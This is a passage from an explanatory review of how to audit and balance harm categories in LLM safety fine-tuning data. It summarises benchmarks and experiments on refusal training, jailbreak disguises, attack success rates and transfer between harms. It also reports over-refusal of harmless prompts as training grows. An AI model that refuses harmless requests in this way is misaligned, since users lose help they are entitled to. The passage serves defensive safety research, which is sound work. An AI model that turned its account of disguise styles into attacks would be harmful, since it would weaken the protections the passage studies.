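Similar imbalances appear in sets that researchers wrote for testing. To build SORRY-Bench, Xie and colleagues pooled 3,656 requests from ten earlier test sets and had GPT-4 assign each one to one of their 44 categories or to "Others". Fraud had about three times as many requests as self-harm. Hacking, sexual content and social stereotypes were also heavily represented, while requests involving personal information or cruelty to animals were scarce. Although the pool averaged more than 80 requests per category, many categories had fewer than ten left after Xie and colleagues removed duplicates and poor-quality requests, so they had to write more to reach ten in each.

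The size of the gap depends partly on how the list defines its categories. SORRY-Bench puts a request for a website that promotes anorexia under harmful and unhealthy behaviours. SimpleSafetyTests, one of the ten sets, groups eating disorders with suicide and self-harm, and the shortage would be smaller under that broader definition. Pooling the sets also gives the larger ones more influence. The category that includes suicide is one of five in SimpleSafetyTests, but the whole set has only 100 requests, compared with 939 in Do-Not-Answer, another of the ten.

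All ten are test sets, so their imbalance is not direct evidence about what developers train on. But developers do reuse test sets for training. Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, combined 2,949 requests from nine public sources into a collection called Egida and used part of it to train models. Five of the nine sources are among the sets that Xie and colleagues audited:

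| Source | Requests in Egida |
|---|---|
| Do-Not-Answer | 669 |
| AdvBench | 520 |
| HarmBench | 307 |
| StrongREJECT | 220 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 |

Together they supply 1,816 requests, or 62 per cent of the total. When Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues labelled the whole collection by hand with 27 topics, they too found a significant imbalance. Some of the sources also borrow from one another; StrongREJECT, for example, includes requests from AdvBench. A developer who trains on any of the collection's requests can no longer use the same ones as a fair test.

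### Carrying out an audit

The first step in an audit is to choose a list of harm categories. A list that seems too detailed is safer, because a developer can merge narrow categories later with no extra work but would have to relabel the examples in a broad category to split it.

Broad labels can also be misleading. *OOD-MMSafe* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test set of 455 questions with images. Self-harm is the second-largest category, with 116 items (25 per cent), but its subcategories are environmental hazards, misuse of tools, toxic substances and risky physical conduct. None is for suicide or deliberate self-injury, and the questions are designed to sound innocent. Someone who saw only the top-level figures would think the set covered self-harm well.

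Merging categories after labelling can have the same effect. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues recommend grouping Egida's 27 topics into broader ones because some are too small to analyse, and their own grouping combines suicide with dangerous activities. Grouping makes sense for comparing attack success rates, but an audit is meant to find small topics, so it should keep the original counts.

Ji, Hong and colleagues report a trade-off between making categories narrow and keeping them distinct. In their data, the labels for economic crime and white-collar crime had a correlation of 0.55. If annotators can't reliably separate two categories, an apparent shortage in one may only mean that its examples were given the other label.

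Next, a language model can label the requests. Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4 the names of all 44 categories, most with a few examples, and told it to choose "Others" whenever it was unsure. Four of the researchers then read every request in "Others" and decided whether the list needed a new category. This is a good way to find missing categories, but it doesn't catch requests that the model confidently puts in the wrong category. Such mistakes are common enough to matter. A classifier that Ji, Hong and colleagues trained on their own annotations identified the exact set of categories only 71.3 per cent of the time.

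Hand-checking should therefore cover a sample from every category, including the ones that look irrelevant to the harm in question. Suppose the model assigns m of N requests to self-harm. If a share p of these are correct, and a share r of all the other requests are really about self-harm, the true number is

m · p + (N − m) · r.

With 10,000 requests, 100 of them labelled self-harm, and p = 0.8, the first term is 80. If one in a hundred of the remaining 9,900 is a missed self-harm request, the second term adds 99 and more than doubles the total. A small random check would probably not settle whether requests have been missed at this rate, because a sample of 100 from the 9,900 would have a 37 per cent chance of containing none. Searching the other categories for words and phrases typical of self-harm requests is a more efficient way to look for missed ones.

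The audit should allow several labels for each request, so that a phishing email can count under both fraud and privacy. When calculating shares, the developer can count a request with two labels as half a request in each category. If 60 of 100 requests concern only fraud and 40 concern both fraud and privacy, fraud gets 80 and privacy gets 20. The full count of 40 is also worth recording, because it is more useful for deciding whether privacy has enough examples.

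Then come the near-duplicates. A common way to find them is the Jaccard similarity, which Xie and colleagues used to check how much their own requests resembled earlier ones. If A and B are the sets of words in two requests, it is

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of words they share divided by the number of different words in both together. Take the template from the Anthropic set. "Tell me an insulting term for lawyers that starts with a B" and the same request with "teachers" and "C" share ten words out of 14, so J is 0.71. A filter with a threshold of 0.8 would keep both, while a threshold of 0.7 would remove one. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues used MinHash, a fast way of estimating this kind of overlap in large collections.

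Word overlap misses paraphrases, so Wen and colleagues compared scenarios using a model that represents the meaning of sentences as numbers. Wang and colleagues used both kinds of filter for STAR-1 and kept less than 8 per cent of the requests they gathered. It's best to filter harmful and harmless requests separately, because a harmless lookalike may share almost all its words with the harmful request it resembles.

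Without this step, repetition can make a category with few distinct requests look well covered. The full BeaverTails release has 333,963 annotated pairs but only 99,734 different ones, because several crowdworkers labelled each pair. The different pairs come from 16,851 different requests, so each request appears about 20 times on average. At that rate, the 2,024 self-harm labels could come from little more than a hundred requests. Repetition can also distort each category's share of the data. If a set had 200 varied hate-speech requests, adding 260 more from the insult template would more than double the category but teach the model very little.

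Jailbreak versions of a request are useful for training, but the audit should count them separately from the original requests. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues reworked their requests in 20 attack styles, which expanded Egida from 2,949 requests to 61,830. A topic with 50 original requests would appear about a thousand times in the larger version but would still cover only 50 harmful goals.

The developer can now count the different requests in each category and calculate the breadth and effective number. Recording how many requests are plain, how many are adversarial, and how many already have a suitable reply also helps. A category with 500 requests but only 30 suitable replies has far fewer than 500 examples ready for fine-tuning.

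Whether the data has a gap depends on where people will use the model. Suppose a company runs a homework helper for teenagers, and 15 per cent of the worrying messages in its logs concern self-harm. Self-harm accounts for only 0.7 per cent of the labels in BeaverTails, so the company has good reason to look for more data on it. Logs can't be the only guide, because some harms that are too serious to ignore are too rare to appear in them. The severity levels in PKU-SafeRLHF offer one way to account for such harms. They separate minor harm, from which a person can recover without outside help, from severe harm, which often affects whole groups and needs a national or international response.

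The comparison should also start from the product's risks rather than the categories in the data. A company that builds a coding assistant needs to know whether its training set includes requests for malicious software. None of the 14 BeaverTails categories covers cybercrime, so counting examples by those categories would not reveal that such requests were missing. SORRY-Bench's list has a malware category, so a count based on it would show zero examples there.

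## Dividing a fixed budget: more categories or more examples

Once an audit has shown how many usable examples each harm category has, a developer with room for only N examples must decide whether each place in the training set goes to a harm that already has plenty of examples or to one that has few or none. Two experiments from 2025 seem to give opposite advice. Pham and colleagues got safer models by spreading a small budget evenly over harm categories, while Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues concluded that the number of examples matters more than their variety.

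### Even draws against random ones

Pham and colleagues used the 2,483 safety examples that Bianchi and colleagues had released. They had a language model label each example with one or more of the 14 BeaverTails categories. Then they added between 50 and 1,000 of these examples to 20,000 Alpaca instructions and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the mixture. Runs with the same number of safety examples differed only in how the researchers picked them.

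A random draw ignores the labels, so it copies whatever imbalance the pool has. Stratified sampling takes the same number from every category. Prototypical sampling also takes the same number from every category, but it picks the most typical examples in each. It represents the meaning of each example d as a list of numbers, E(d). The centre of category c, or centroid, is the average over the examples D_c in that category:

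v_c = (1 / |D_c|) · Σ E(d), summed over all d in D_c.

Each example's score is the cosine similarity between E(d) and v_c, and the highest-scoring examples go into the training set.

Pham and colleagues tested even and typical draws from the whole pool, and again from clear refusals of harmful requests only. In their test of four types of example, clear refusals had reduced harmful output most. The table gives mean harm scores on the BeaverTails test prompts. Without safety examples, the score was 2.37. The ± figures are confidence intervals over repeated draws. A typical draw always picks the same examples, so it has a single run and no interval.

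| Examples | Random | Even | Typical | Even, refusals only | Typical, refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 ± 0.06 | 2.13 ± 0.05 | 2.06 | 2.07 ± 0.04 | 2.09 |
| 100 | 1.84 ± 0.09 | 1.82 ± 0.20 | 1.52 | 1.59 ± 0.13 | 1.48 |
| 150 | 1.48 ± 0.11 | 1.32 ± 0.06 | 1.23 | 1.19 ± 0.14 | 1.20 |
| 250 | 0.95 ± 0.09 | 0.88 ± 0.07 | 0.95 | 0.80 ± 0.08 | 0.89 |
| 350 | 0.75 ± 0.06 | 0.73 ± 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.72 ± 0.04 | 0.90 |
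| 500 | 0.64 ± 0.04 | 0.64 ± 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.61 ± 0.06 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 ± 0.03 | 0.53 ± 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.53 ± 0.04 | 0.61 |

Drawing examples evenly across categories did better than drawing them at random at six of the seven sizes and tied at 500. The two intervals barely touch at 150 examples but overlap a good deal at 100 and 250. The advantage is probably real, since it appears at nearly every size, but it is small.

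One way to judge its size is to ask how many more random examples would have done the same job. Going from 150 to 250 random examples lowers the score from 1.48 to 0.95, or by about 0.0053 per example. At 150, the even draw is 0.16 better than the random one, so evenness is worth

0.16 / 0.0053 ≈ 30

random examples. The same calculation gives about 35 examples at 250 and 27 at 350, but only about five at 50 and three at 100. These figures assume a straight line between one size and the next. The real curve is steeper near 150 than near 250, so the true figure at 150 may be closer to 22.

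The results were similar for disguised requests. On the adversarial part of SALAD-Bench, the attack success rate was 27.4 per cent after training on 150 random examples and 23.4 per cent after training on 150 drawn evenly across categories, about the same reduction as adding 31 random examples would give. With 350 examples, the even draw did very slightly worse than the random one (10.7 against 10.5 per cent).

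Thirty examples is a fifth of a set of 150, which matters if experts have to write each one, but much less if a model can write them. In a side experiment, Pham and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write new refusals for about 3,000 BeaverTails requests, which cost about 70 cents.

The two methods also become harder to tell apart as the sample grows, however much evenness helps. A sample of 1,000 takes 40 per cent of the pool, so an even sample and a random one of that size will share about 400 examples, compared with about nine for samples of 150. An even sample of 1,000 also needs about 71 examples from each category, and the pool may not have that many for its rarer harms.

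More importantly, most of the random sets in this experiment must have covered most of the 14 categories, with too many examples of some and too few of others. Even a harm that makes up only 2 per cent of the pool has just a 5 per cent chance of being absent from a random draw of 150. The comparison therefore shows the benefit of correcting such an imbalance, but provides little evidence about the effect of leaving a harm out altogether.

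### Refusals and typical examples

The largest gains came from combining even draws with clear refusals. At 150 examples, this lowered the harm score from 1.48 to 1.19, but it changed two things at once:

| 150 examples | Random draw | Even draw |
|---|---|---|
| All types of example | 1.48 | 1.32 |
| Refusals only | not in the main results | 1.19 |

Drawing examples evenly across categories accounts for 0.16 of the improvement when the examples are of all types, and using only refusals accounts for another 0.13 when the draw is even. Without a score for a random draw of 150 refusals, it is unclear whether an even draw still helps when every example is a refusal. That score might have been 1.35, which would mean an even draw still helps, or 1.19, which would mean it makes no difference.

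Pham and colleagues did draw refusals at random in their side experiment with BeaverTails. Models trained on the new refusals had lower attack success rates at every size than models trained on a random mixture of safe BeaverTails pairs. But the two sets contained different requests, and GPT-4o mini wrote the refusals, while the much weaker Alpaca-7B wrote the other replies. The result supports using refusals but doesn't fill the gap in the table.

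Typical examples worked better than random ones in small sets but worse in larger ones. With 100 examples, the typical set scored 1.52 and the random set 1.84 (lower is better). The two were level at 250, and the typical set was worse from 350 on. This is probably because the requests nearest the centre of a category resemble one another, so the model learns the common form of the harm from the first few and the rest mostly repeat it.

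Small differences between these single runs probably mean little, because measured harm sometimes rose when refusals were added. Pham and colleagues also tried a method that needs no labels, in which each example goes to the category whose BeaverTails examples it most resembles. With refusals only, this method's harm score rose from 1.39 at 100 examples to 1.44 at 150. With the typical draw of refusals, the harm score rose from 0.89 at 250 examples to 0.90 at 350, and the attack success rate rose from 13.1 to 15.2 per cent. Both methods take the top of a ranked list, so the larger set should contain nearly all of the smaller one, and the added refusals are unlikely to have made the model more harmful.

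The best-known figure from this work also comes from the score of 1.39. In their abstract, Pham and colleagues report a reduction in harmfulness of up to 41 per cent with only 0.05 per cent additional training data. *How to Fine-Tune Safely on a Budget* (Pham, Thalanki and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the same work, repeats both numbers. The fall from 2.37 to 1.39 is 41 per cent, but it took 100 examples, which is 0.5 per cent of 20,000. An addition of 0.05 per cent would be ten examples, and the smallest set they tested had 50. A random draw of 100 lowers the score by 22 per cent, so careful selection accounts for only about half of the reduction.

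As a check, Pham and colleagues tested four other models, comparing refusals drawn at random with refusals drawn evenly across categories. The even draws gave lower scores on every model, though at 100 examples the difference ranged from 0.23 for the base version of Llama 3 to only 0.02 for Mistral. The starting model made a much larger difference. With 100 random examples, the base version of Llama 3 scored 1.80 and the chat version scored 0.83.

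The Llama 2 7B model in the main experiment was almost certainly a base model, with no safety training. After 50 random examples, it scored 2.16, close to the 2.09 of base Llama 3 and far from the 1.28 of the chat version. Such a model has few refusals to forget, so although the paper's title refers to forgetting, the main results are better evidence of how a model first learns to refuse.

### More topics for models that already refuse

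Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues tested how much a further round of DPO could protect four chat models against jailbreaks. The models were Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 72 billion. Meta and Alibaba had already trained all four to refuse harmful requests, partly with DPO.

They built the training pairs from each model's own unsafe answers. They gave the model harmful requests from their Egida collection, both plain and disguised, and kept the requests it answered unsafely. The unsafe answer became the dispreferred reply. The preferred reply was a safe answer to the plain version of the request, written by one of two other models. This gave 2,153 to 6,410 pairs per model.

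The training requests covered six broad topics, including violent crime, cybercrime and hate. The Egida test requests covered three others: illegal weapons and substances, non-violent crime, and health. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues also used different attack styles for training and testing, so the test measured how well the training carried over to new topics and new attack styles.

Training on all the available pairs lowered attack success rates by 10 to 30 percentage points. Most of the improvement came within the first 2,000 pairs, except in the smaller Qwen model, which kept improving steadily as the set grew. Model family mattered more than size. After training on 1,000 pairs, the 8-billion-parameter Llama was safer than the 72-billion-parameter Qwen.

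To measure the effect of variety, they trained the models on one, two, four or all six topics, and separately on one, two, four, eight or 12 attack styles. More variety lowered the attack success rate in some cases, but not significantly. The volume of data had a stronger effect. They concluded that variety helps but is "not fundamental", and that a safety dataset for DPO should have at least thousands of examples.

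It is not clear whether these comparisons hold the total constant. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues never say that they do, and the captions to their full results describe "an increasing number of samples, obtained from an increasing number of topics". They may have compared one topic with six at each of several sizes, which would be a fair test of variety. Or the total may have risen with the number of topics. In that case, adding both topics and examples made little difference, which would be odd given how much volume helped elsewhere in the study. The first reading is more likely, but the claim that volume matters more than variety depends on a detail that the paper leaves out.

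A larger set usually also means more training, which complicates the volume effect. If a model goes through every example the same number of times, doubling the set also doubles the number of updates to its weights. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, point this out about their own DPO experiment, in which they trained a small Qwen chat model on between 100 and 63,094 pairs. Safety generally improved as the set grew. At the same size, the model also did better with pairs that contrasted a safe reply with an unsafe one than with unfiltered pairs, so the same number of pairs can improve safety by quite different amounts.

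Training on more examples also increased over-refusal in some models. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues tested this with OR-Bench, a large set of harmless prompts that look harmful. The 70-billion-parameter Llama's refusal rate began to rise after about 2,000 pairs and passed 20 per cent at nearly 4,000, while the other three models' rates stayed roughly stable. In further runs, they added requests from other sources, using up to 100,000 examples. With 50,000, the smaller Llama refused up to 35 per cent of the main set of prompts and 70 per cent of a harder set. The larger Qwen model's refusal rate hardly changed even with 100,000.

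Two features of the experiment make the threshold of 2,000 hard to apply elsewhere. The researchers trained the two large models with a learning rate ten times that of the small ones, so the early rise in the 70-billion-parameter Llama may be partly due to the higher learning rate. They also counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I apologize", which can misclassify a reply that apologises and then helps.

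Guan and colleagues tested breadth more directly, also on models that already had safety training. They ran DPO on three chat models with one of four datasets: 1,500 pairs from across the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, 1,500 on physical harm, 1,500 on toxicity, or 787 on cybercrime. Training on a single kind of harm also made the models safer in general. This agrees with the Egida result, but the tests for each kind of harm had only 67 to 75 requests, so one changed answer moves the rate by more than a percentage point.

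### Narrow sets on untrained models

In *TRIDENT*, Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a model without safety training gets examples of only a few harms, which none of these experiments did. They had a language model play thousands of invented characters, such as a hacker or a corrupt politician, and write the harmful requests each might make, covering 14 broad kinds of harm. TRIDENT-Core has plain requests, and TRIDENT-Edge adds disguises to them. They then varied the wording, the harms and the attack styles separately, training the base version of Llama 3.1 8B each time.

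The test of harms compared a training set covering only violent and non-violent crimes with one covering all 14 kinds of harm. Both sets used requests of similar length, to hold the wording roughly constant. Both made the model safer on every kind of harm, including the 12 that the narrow set left out. The narrow set worked somewhat better on the two kinds it covered and worse on the others. A base model can therefore learn something about refusing harms it has never seen in safety training, but less than it learns from examples of those harms.

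The size of the difference is hard to judge because Wu and colleagues show the result only as a chart and don't state the size of either set. The narrow set was also broader than "two out of 14" suggests. Its two categories, violent and non-violent crimes, account for 23 of the 100 harms in their finer list, including terrorism, domestic violence, fraud, drug crime and labour trafficking. When they mapped the requests by meaning, requests in these two categories spread across the whole map, while those in the other 12 formed separate clusters. A set limited to defamation and election misinformation, for example, would have been a harder test and might have done much worse on other categories.

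The results on wording are clearer. Wu and colleagues compared 3,000 examples from TRIDENT-Core with two less varied sets of the same size. They made one by having a model rewrite the requests in simpler vocabulary, and the other by picking requests that resembled one another. They count an attack as successful only if the reply gets the worst of five harm ratings, so their success rates look low compared with those in other studies. Averaged over seven tests, the rate was 27 per cent for the untrained model, 19 per cent with either of the less varied sets and 12 per cent with the TRIDENT-Core examples.

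The set rewritten in simpler vocabulary is better evidence about the effect of wording, because the rewriting was meant to keep each request's harmful intent. Picking similar requests probably also removed some kinds of harm, so that set may have been narrower in topic as well as in wording. Still, varied wording roughly doubled the benefit of 3,000 examples. A developer who fills each category's quota with requests from one template would lose much of that benefit.

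Attack style also made a difference. Wu and colleagues disguised the same requests with one simple rewording, one family of more elaborate methods, or a mixture of six methods.

| Training set | Average attack success over seven tests, per cent | On AdvBench requests in a role-play disguise, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37 | 44 |
| One simple rewording | 24 | 49 |
| One family of disguises | 20 | 36 |
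| Six methods | 10 | 9 |

Training on the simple rewording gave no protection against the role-play disguise. Training on the six-method set gave a lot, but role-play was one of the six methods, so the last column mostly shows the value of having seen an attack before. The six-method set also had the advantage of including only disguises that had got past Llama 3.1 8B, a filter Wu and colleagues don't mention for the other two sets.

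This finding may be compatible with the Egida result, where extra attack styles added little. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues tested only disguises that were absent from training, and their models already had some refusal training. Adding a new attack style to the training set may protect well against that style but do little against others.

Wu and colleagues also compared seven safety datasets, taking 3,000 examples from each, and their figures allow a rough check on evenness. They sorted each dataset into the 100 finer harms and computed the entropy of the shares,

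H = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k.

The quantity 2^H also measures the effective number of categories, but it gives rare harms more weight than the inverse Simpson index does. It equals 100 when all 100 harms have equal shares. The table lists 2^H for each training set, along with the average attack success rate of the base Llama 3.1 8B after training on that set. Without this training, the rate was 38 per cent.

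| Dataset | Effective number of harms | Attack success, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| AttaQ | 34 | 13 |
| AART | 37 | 12 |
| Safe-RLHF | 38 | 19 |
| WildJailbreak | 45 | 10 |
| Anthropic red-team data | 46 | 32 |
| WildChat | 47 | 17 |
| TRIDENT | 74 | 7 |

TRIDENT is by far the most even dataset and has the lowest rate. However, its effective number is for TRIDENT-Core, while the training examples came from TRIDENT-Edge, which also has disguises. One of the seven tests also uses requests from TRIDENT-Edge. There is no sign that evenness helps among the other six datasets, since the two least even, AttaQ and AART, did better than the most even, WildChat.

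The replies seem to matter more than the balance of categories. AttaQ, AART, WildJailbreak and WildChat lacked suitable replies, so Wu and colleagues generated them with the method they had used for TRIDENT. The Anthropic and Safe-RLHF sets kept their own replies and had the two highest rates. A developer with uneven categories and poor replies should probably rewrite the replies first.

Another experiment on a model without safety training also found a small gain from spreading the examples over topics, as Pham and colleagues did. For one selection of 1,200 TRIDENT-Core examples, Li and colleagues grouped the requests into clusters by meaning and took representatives of each cluster, which is close to drawing evenly from each topic. The attack success rate, averaged over six tests, was 12.2 per cent, compared with 13.1 per cent for a random draw.

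### Why the answers differ

The experiments disagree less once it is clear what each one varied and where it looked for the effect.

| Experiment | Starting model | What varied | Where the effect was measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pham and colleagues | Base | Evenness over 14 categories | The same 14 categories |
| Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues | Chat | Breadth, from one to six topics | Three topics absent from training |
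| Guan and colleagues | Chat | One kind of harm or a general mix | Each kind of harm and a general test |
| Wu and colleagues | Base | Breadth, two or 14 kinds of harm | All 14 kinds |

A simple model helps to connect them. Suppose that an example in one category is worth a full example there and a fraction t of an example in every other category. With N examples in total, category k then has the benefit of

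r_k = n_k + t · (N − n_k)

relevant examples. If t is 0, refusals do not transfer at all, and if t is 1, the categories make no difference. In reality t would vary from one pair of harms to another, but a single value is enough to show the pattern.

For a harm that is absent from the training set, n_k is zero and r_k is t · N, which depends on the total but not on how many other harms share it. The Egida tests used only such harms, so they would tend to show that volume matters and variety does not, even if every added topic greatly improved refusals on that topic. Their result is good evidence that more examples help with harms nobody thought to include, but not that a developer can safely ignore a harm that appears in the audit as a gap.

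Wu and colleagues found that concentrating the examples on two kinds of harm raised r_k for those two and lowered it for the other 12. The model still improved on the harms without examples, so t was above zero even in a base model.

The model also explains why Pham and colleagues gained so little from an even division. The more refusals transfer between harms, the less an even division helps. Suppose 200 examples are split among ten categories, with 110 in the largest and ten in each of the others. An even division would give each category 20. With no transfer, this would raise a small category from ten relevant examples to 20, and the developer would need another 200 examples in the old proportions to match that. With t at 0.5, it would raise the category from 105 to 110, and the developer could match that with about ten more examples in the old proportions.

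Transfer is probably stronger in a chat model, which has already learned to refuse many kinds of request and may only need to do so more consistently. This is a guess, because none of these experiments measured t in a base and a chat model under the same conditions. It still suggests that a developer who starts from a base model has less reason to rely on the Egida result and more reason to give each serious harm some of its own examples.

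Once a set has more than a few hundred examples, moving some from the largest categories to missing harms should raise the average harm score very little. In the random draws of Pham and colleagues, each added example lowered the score by about 0.007 between 100 and 150 examples, but by only 0.00014 between 500 and 1,000. At the second rate, taking 50 examples from the largest categories of a 1,000-example set would raise the average score by less than 0.01 and make room for ten examples of each of five missing harms.

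## Which categories need examples of their own

A developer with a long list of harm categories may not be able to add enough examples to every category that has few. New examples help most in the categories that the rest of the training set protects least. Which categories those are depends on how far training a model to refuse one kind of harmful request also leads it to refuse other kinds.

### How transfer changes the answer

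Suppose a training set has 500 examples split between two categories. As before, let t be the value to a category of an example from the other category, as a fraction of the value of one of its own. The formula below gives the share of harmful requests in a category that get an unsafe reply. The formula and its constants are invented for illustration.

unsafe rate = exp( −(own + t · other) / 150 )

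Without safety examples, the model answers every harmful request unsafely. Every additional 150 relevant examples reduce the rate of unsafe answers by 63 per cent. The table shows this rate, in per cent, for an uneven split and an even one.

| Transfer | 450/50 split: large category | 450/50 split: small category | Even split: each category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full (t = 1) | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Half (t = 0.5) | 4 | 16 | 8 |
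| None (t = 0) | 5 | 72 | 19 |

The split makes no difference with full transfer, but with no transfer the uneven split leaves the small category almost unprotected. Half transfer is the easiest case to misjudge, because the average failure rate over the two categories is only slightly higher with the uneven split (10 per cent) than with the even one (8 per cent). With the uneven split, however, the small category fails nearly four times as often as the large one.

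The formula also shows when a category needs no examples of its own. Reducing its unsafe rate to 10 per cent takes the equivalent of about 345 relevant examples. If the training set has 500 examples of other harms, t must therefore be at least 0.69, but if it has 2,000, a t of 0.17 is enough. For a harm so serious that the developer will accept an unsafe rate of only 1 per cent, t must be at least 0.35 even with 2,000 examples of other harms. A category may therefore need its own examples in a small training set but not in a large one, and developers should be least willing to rely on transfer for the most serious harms.

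### How far refusals transfer

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both found that refusals carry over to harms absent from training. In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) at Cohere For AI, Cohere's research lab, tested transfer in both directions between global and local harms. They paid native speakers of eight languages to write roughly 900 harmful prompts per language and label each one global or local. People anywhere would recognise a global harm, such as a question in Spanish about how many detergent capsules it would take to kill oneself. Recognising a local harm takes cultural knowledge, as with a Filipino prompt about why the Badjao, an indigenous group whom the education system has left out, should not go to school.

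A language model then rephrased 100 of the prompts in each language, half global and half local, to produce a training set of 5,457 safety examples. Aakanksha and colleagues trained an early version of Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model, on the global examples only, the local examples only, or both, once with safety examples as 15 per cent of the training data and once with safety examples alone. The table gives the percentage of harmful replies in the 15 per cent runs. Before this training, the rates were about 26 per cent on local prompts and 36 per cent on global ones, calculated from the reductions they report.

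| Test prompts | Training method | Global only | Local only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | SFT | 11.4 | 10.9 | 10.5 |
| Local | SFT, then DPO | 10.7 | 7.6 | 10.6 |
| Global | SFT | 12.7 | 11.0 | 12.6 |
| Global | SFT, then DPO | 12.2 | 8.0 | 12.9 |

Models trained only on local harms did best, even on global prompts. But local harms hardly seemed to need examples of their own when the training data covered global harms. Training on global harms alone more than halved the rate of harmful responses to local prompts, and adding local examples lowered it by less than another point.

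Transfer alone can't explain this, because a local example would have to reduce global harms more than a global example does, which means a t above 1. The local examples may have been better training material for some other reason, perhaps because a model learns more from subtler requests. The result could also be due to chance, since the comparison doesn't include repeated training runs. Aakanksha and colleagues also don't report the number of safety examples in each run, and they acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of volume from the effect of example type.

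GPT-4's judgements are another source of uncertainty. When human annotators checked a sample of replies from the DPO model trained on both types, they marked 30.5 per cent as harmful, while GPT-4 marked only 14.4 per cent. There is also at least one exception to the average results. In French, that model gave more harmful replies to local prompts than the original model had, although its overall rate in French fell.

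Hate speech or violence can be either global or local, so global and local are not harm categories in the usual sense. The experiment shows that refusals transfer between widely recognised harms and culturally specific ones, but it doesn't measure how well they transfer from, say, fraud to self-harm.

In a study of models that handle images, the harms tested differed more from those in training. Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, studied requests to mark something in a picture with a point or a box, which a robot or another program could then act on. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on refusals of requests involving direct harm or social bias. They then tested it on robot safety, which was absent from training, using requests such as one to mark an object that would roll off a conveyor belt and injure someone. The refusal rate for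 requests to mark an object rose from 4.9 to 68.9 per cent.

Transfer was uneven within that new category, however. The model refused 97.2 per cent of requests to harm a person, but only 59 per cent of those to damage the robot and 64 per cent of those to damage property. The test had only 164 requests, so these figures are rough, but the gap is large, and a developer who looked only at the average would miss it.

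Transfer also depended on the form of the reply. Shayegani and colleagues trained one version of the model on refusals of questions that call for a written answer. On robot safety, its refusal rate for written questions rose from 45.7 to 63.4 per cent, but its rate for requests to mark an object fell from 4.9 to 3 per cent. A version trained only on refusals to mark objects improved on both. That version had 100 refusals to learn from, while the first had only 20. But 20 were enough to improve the first version's written answers, so the smaller number is unlikely to fully explain why it did not improve on requests to mark objects.

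A category needs its own examples when a refusal isn't the best reply. Someone who mentions suicide needs a response that takes the distress seriously and points to help, and a model can't learn to write one from refusals about fraud or weapons. Self-harm therefore needs its own examples even if refusal transfers to it perfectly from other categories. The same goes for any category whose policy calls for partial help, such as general information without operational detail.

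### General and category-specific harm signals

Safety training may transfer between categories because a model represents different harms in a partly shared way. If requests about fraud and weapons both activate a general signal of harmfulness, training the model to refuse one should help it refuse the other. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, tried to separate this general signal from the signals specific to each category. They studied 11 risk categories in three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

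For each category, they assembled 100 pairs of requests that were alike in topic and form but differed in intent, such as plans for a hidden indoor operation to grow cannabis or tomatoes. They recorded the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, at the last token of each request. Subtracting the average for the harmless requests from the average for the harmful ones gave a direction v_c for category c. A pooled set of pairs from all 11 categories gave a general harm direction in the same way. If g is that direction scaled to length one, the category-specific remainder is

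r_c = v_c − (v_c · g) g,

which is v_c with everything that points along the general direction taken out.

Park and colleagues then added each remainder to the model's activity while it read harmless instructions, and asked the model whether the instruction could cause harm. If the remainder held only information about the topic, the answers should hardly have changed, but for some categories they changed a great deal. The remainders for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence had the largest effects in all three models. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy had smaller effects, and those for malware, economic harm, fraud, political campaigning and financial advice had little or none. The order of the categories was similar across the models, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97.

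The effect on refusals was less consistent. In Qwen2.5-7B, the remainder for hate, harassment and violence raised the share of harmless instructions that the model classified as harmful by 60.6 percentage points, but it made the model refuse only 1 per cent of them. The remainder for illegal activity raised that share by only 5.1 points but made the model refuse 7.1 per cent of the instructions. A model can therefore classify a request as harmful without refusing it, and a category may need examples to teach either classification or refusal.

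The general and specific signals also interact. Adding a category's remainder at one layer usually strengthened the general harm signal in later layers, even though the two did not overlap at the layer where the researchers added it.

Park and colleagues didn't vary any training data, so their study doesn't show that transfer is enough for fraud and malware while hate and adult content need their own examples. They also kept only pairs in which the model already refused the harmful request, so their results don't show which requests a model would fail to refuse after training on too few examples. The list of affected categories is most useful for choosing which ones to test first.

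### Does thin coverage leave weak spots?

If transfer is incomplete, a trained model should do worse on categories with few examples than on others. The best direct evidence is still from Wu and colleagues, who found that a base model trained on two kinds of crime improved less on the other 12 kinds of harm than one trained on all 14. Two seemingly relevant studies from 2026 add little support.

In *Dialectics of Alignment*, Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected safe replies in four categories and tested models on those four and 15 others. They fine-tuned the base model Mistral-7B directly on the safe replies and reported results by category for "200" and "500" samples. The 200-sample results match those of a model trained on 800 examples, so "200" is probably the count for each of the four categories.

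The main results column, labelled "Safe", gives the share of replies that GPT-4o judged safe, so higher is better, unlike with an attack success rate. The table below gives averages calculated from the category results, along with two individual categories. The last column covers a different method, SafeMoE-4, which also used 800 safe examples.

| Share of safe replies, per cent | Before training | 200 samples | 500 samples | SafeMoE-4 |
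|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four categories with safe examples | 16.1 | 16.0 | 11.9 | 83.5 |
| Fifteen categories without | 17.7 | 20.0 | 14.5 | 87.3 |
| Drugs and weapons (with) | 18.1 | 17.0 | 9.0 | 73.5 |
| Human trafficking (without) | 14.3 | 6.5 | 3.6 | 81.7 |

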